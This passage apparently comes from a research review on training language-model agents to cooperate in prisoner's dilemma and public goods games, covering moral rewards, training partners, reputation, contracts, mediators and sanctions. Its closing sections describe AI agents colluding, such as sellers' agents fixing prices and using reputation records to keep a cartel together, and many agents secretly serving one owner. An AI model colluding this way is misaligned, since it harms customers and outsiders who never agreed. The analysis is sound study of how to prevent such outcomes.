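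They tested several scoring rules. A selfish reward counts only the model's own points. A *utilitarian* reward adds both players' points together, following the view that the best act is the one with the best consequences for everyone. A *deontological* reward subtracts points when the model defects against a partner who has just cooperated, following the view that some acts are wrong in themselves. They also combined the deontological penalty with the selfish reward.

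The payoffs that Bin Tareaf uses in SILICA show what two of these rewards teach.

| Model's move | Partner's move | Selfish reward | Utilitarian reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 6 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 5 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 5 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 2 |

The selfish reward is higher for defecting in any single round. The utilitarian reward is always higher for cooperating, even against a partner who defects every time, so a model trained on it is not rewarded for protecting itself. Tennant and colleagues' utilitarian model cooperated whatever its opponent had done.

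The deontological penalty does not have this effect because it never applies after a partner has defected, leaving the model free to retaliate or forgive. If the reward also counts the model's own points, retaliating against a persistent defector becomes slightly better than forgiving, because it earns 1 point instead of 0. Against a steady cooperator, defecting gains 2 points, so any penalty above 2 makes cooperation the better choice. Combining the penalty with the model's own points therefore comes closest to the conditional cooperation seen in people.

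Moral rewards could also make a model unlearn a selfish strategy from earlier training. Some of the moral strategies carried over to other two-player games with different payoffs. *MoralReason* (2025) argues that this does not prove the model had learned a general principle, because the test games were too similar to the training game and the training was too extensive. A model that had learned only to pick the cooperative option would also do well in the stag hunt, where mutual cooperation is best for everyone. *MoralReason* also criticises training that scores only the final choice, because this makes it hard to tell how the model reached that choice.

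This objection matters because, in NormGym, fine-tuning greatly improved a small model's accuracy on the practice exercises but hardly helped in the full test.

A model can also learn from worked examples instead of trial and error. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Chen and Hansen (2025) calculated the best choices for two hypothetical types of player in a prisoner's dilemma where the second player sees the first player's move. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on those choices. One type is purely self-interested. The other is *homo moralis*, an economists' model of someone who also gives weight to what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

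For simplicity, both imaginary players had the same fixed expectations about what others would do. A model can therefore learn a preference from the examples, but not how to revise its expectations after several rounds with a player who keeps free-riding, which many models seem to do poorly.

### Training against other players

The partners a model plays with during training affect what it learns as much as the reward does. Suppose developers reward a model only for its own points over ten rounds and compare three simple strategies.

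| Model's strategy | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects | Partner always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Always defect | 14 | 10 | 50 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 | 30 |

If half the partners play tit-for-tat and half always defect, tit-for-tat earns an average of 19.5 points, compared with 15 for always cooperating and 12 for always defecting, so a selfish reward would favour reciprocity. If the model also meets partners that always cooperate, and meets all three kinds equally often, always defecting does best, with 24.7 points compared with 23 for tit-for-tat and 20 for always cooperating. Always defecting earns 50 points from each partner that always cooperates, which more than makes up for its lower score against tit-for-tat players.

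Developers could therefore train a ruthless model by training it against overly cooperative models. They could also produce an exploitable one by pairing it only with tit-for-tat, against which unconditional cooperation earns as much as reciprocity. Real training involves many more strategies, and the partners learn too, so this arithmetic shows only why a cooperation rate measured among similar agents is weak evidence of resistance to exploitation. A useful test would also report how much a persistent defector can earn from the trained model.

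Some models already adjust to uncooperative partners without special training. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) had models play morally loaded versions of the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game against one another and against programs that always cooperated or always defected. In both games, Claude 3.7 Sonnet adjusted strongly to opponents that always defected, yet it stayed relatively cooperative overall in the prisoner's dilemma. DeepSeek-R1 adjusted in the public goods game but consistently defected in the prisoner's dilemma, whatever its opponent did.

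### Changing the rules around agents

Training one model well does not control how the other models it meets behave. *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (Centre for Human Progress, 2026) argues that agents can each serve their user faithfully and still produce results nobody wanted, just as drivers acting in good faith produce a traffic jam. The Centre's programme, led by the psychologist Sydney Levine and the economic psychologist Michael Muthukrishna, will measure how reliably agents reason about rules and agreements. It will also test which mechanisms from human societies help groups of agents cooperate, using more lifelike simulations than most earlier work. This research is still planned, so it does not yet show that any of these mechanisms works.

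The simplest mechanism is a lasting identity. In the payoffs above, defecting against a cooperator immediately gains 2 points. If the partner then defects in every later round, the defector loses 2 points each time, so defecting loses points overall if the two meet at least twice more. An agent that can return under a new name avoids those losses. Identity may be harder to secure for software than for people, since an operator can restart an agent or launch a thousand copies.

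A reputation record extends this to partners who have never met. In theoretical models that Han and colleagues review, agents that direct help to those with a good reputation can bring about large-scale cooperation. Language models' results in the donor game have been less consistent, with some models doing better than others. The record also has to be fair, which would be a problem if the record-keeper were one of the models that Wei and colleagues found too quick to condemn justified refusals.

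A contract can make cooperation serve each player's own interest. In the payoffs above, defecting gains a player at most 2 points, so an enforceable fine of 3 points would leave the defector worse off. The terms still have to suit the game. In GT-HarmBench, binding agreements made collisions in the game of chicken more common because each player expected the other to give way. A contract that specified which player must give way would avoid this problem.

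A *mediator* plays on behalf of anyone who chooses to use it. In a prisoner's dilemma, it could cooperate for both players if both use it and, if only one does, defect for that player. A player whose partner uses the mediator earns 3 points by using it too and at most 1 by staying out. If the partner stays out, using the mediator earns the same as defecting. Using it is therefore never worse than defecting, so even two selfish players have good reason to use it. This mediator follows a fixed rule, and the players must trust it to do so.

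A mediator that uses a language model to settle disputes also needs good judgement. The Centre for Human Progress cites a 2026 study by Tennant and colleagues in which four frontier models changed a moral judgement in 0 to 22% of cases when the same considerations came in a different order. At the top of that range, the outcome of roughly one dispute in five could depend on which side spoke first. People's moral judgements can also depend on order, so this figure alone does not show a gap between models and people. A mediator could reduce the problem by hearing each case in both orders and passing it to a person when the answers differ.

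Enforcement also takes resources, and the Centre for Human Progress notes that designers can decide which AI agents supply them. In the four-player public goods game, a levy of 1.25 points per player would cover the five punishment points needed to deter a lone free-rider, and no player could save points by declining to punish.

Institutions work on models with very different motives, including those a competitor trained badly, but only where agents take part and someone enforces the rules. Agents running on o1-mini mostly avoided the group with sanctions, and nobody acted on complaints in Vending-Bench Arena. Training is more useful in such places because its effects persist when nobody is watching. Fixed rules can also become harmful when circumstances change, as they did for Niranjani and colleagues' agents once contributing made the group poorer.

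### When cooperation invites exploitation or collusion

Whether unconditional cooperators help a group depends on who else is in it. Han and colleagues cite experiments in which steady cooperators sustained cooperation among more self-interested people. They also cite theoretical models in which a small share of such agents was enough, though the benefit depends on how strongly the population favours successful strategies. But Hintze and Adami's simulation found that agents that always cooperate did not help cooperation become established.

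A worked example shows how the same agent can do both. Suppose one agent in the Zurich game contributes all 20 tokens every round. Each of the other three contributes nine tenths of what the rest of the group gave on average in the previous round. Without the committed agent, contributions would sink towards zero and everyone would end up with about 20 tokens. With it, the three settle at 15 tokens each:

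0.9 × (15 + 15 + 20) ÷ 3 = 15

| Other three players | Committed agent ends with | Each other player ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Contribute nine tenths of the others' average | 26 | 31 |
| Contribute nothing | 8 | 28 |

The committed agent earns more among conditional cooperators than it would have in a group that had stopped contributing. But among free-riders it loses more than half of its endowment every round, and those tokens may belong to its principal. The mixed groups of GPT-4o and o1 agents were closer to the free-rider case, since o1 raised its contributions only a little when its partners were generous. An agent that starts generously and stops when nobody follows would keep most of the benefit among conditional cooperators and lose less among free-riders.

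Collusion is harder to prevent, because it requires agents to cooperate well. A utilitarian reward that counts only the players would encourage it. In the earlier example of an outsider who loses 1 token for every token in the pool, each token contributed gains the players 0.6 tokens together, so training would teach the model to contribute. If the reward also counted the outsider, each token contributed would produce a net loss of 0.4 tokens, and training would teach the model not to contribute. Developers who use such rewards have to decide whose losses count, and in a real market they may not know everyone affected.

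Reputation and punishment can make collusion worse. If sellers have agreed on prices, a record of broken promises would count against a seller who lowered its price, and the others could use that record to keep the cartel together. Leibo and colleagues note that appropriateness can stabilise bad behaviour as well as good, and the Centre for Human Progress warns that sanctions enforce harmful customs as readily as useful ones.

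The Centre therefore plans to judge the norms that agents settle on against explicit standards of fairness. One candidate is *contractualism*, which ties right and wrong to what the people affected could agree to. Under that standard, the price agreement would also have to be acceptable to the customers, who would have little reason to accept it.

Han and colleagues point out that artificial agents usually act independently in theoretical models, but real ones may belong to one company or serve the same interest group. A hundred agents with separate names and good records could still be following a single owner's plan, so an identity system meant to prevent collusion would have to record who controls each agent as well as what it has done.
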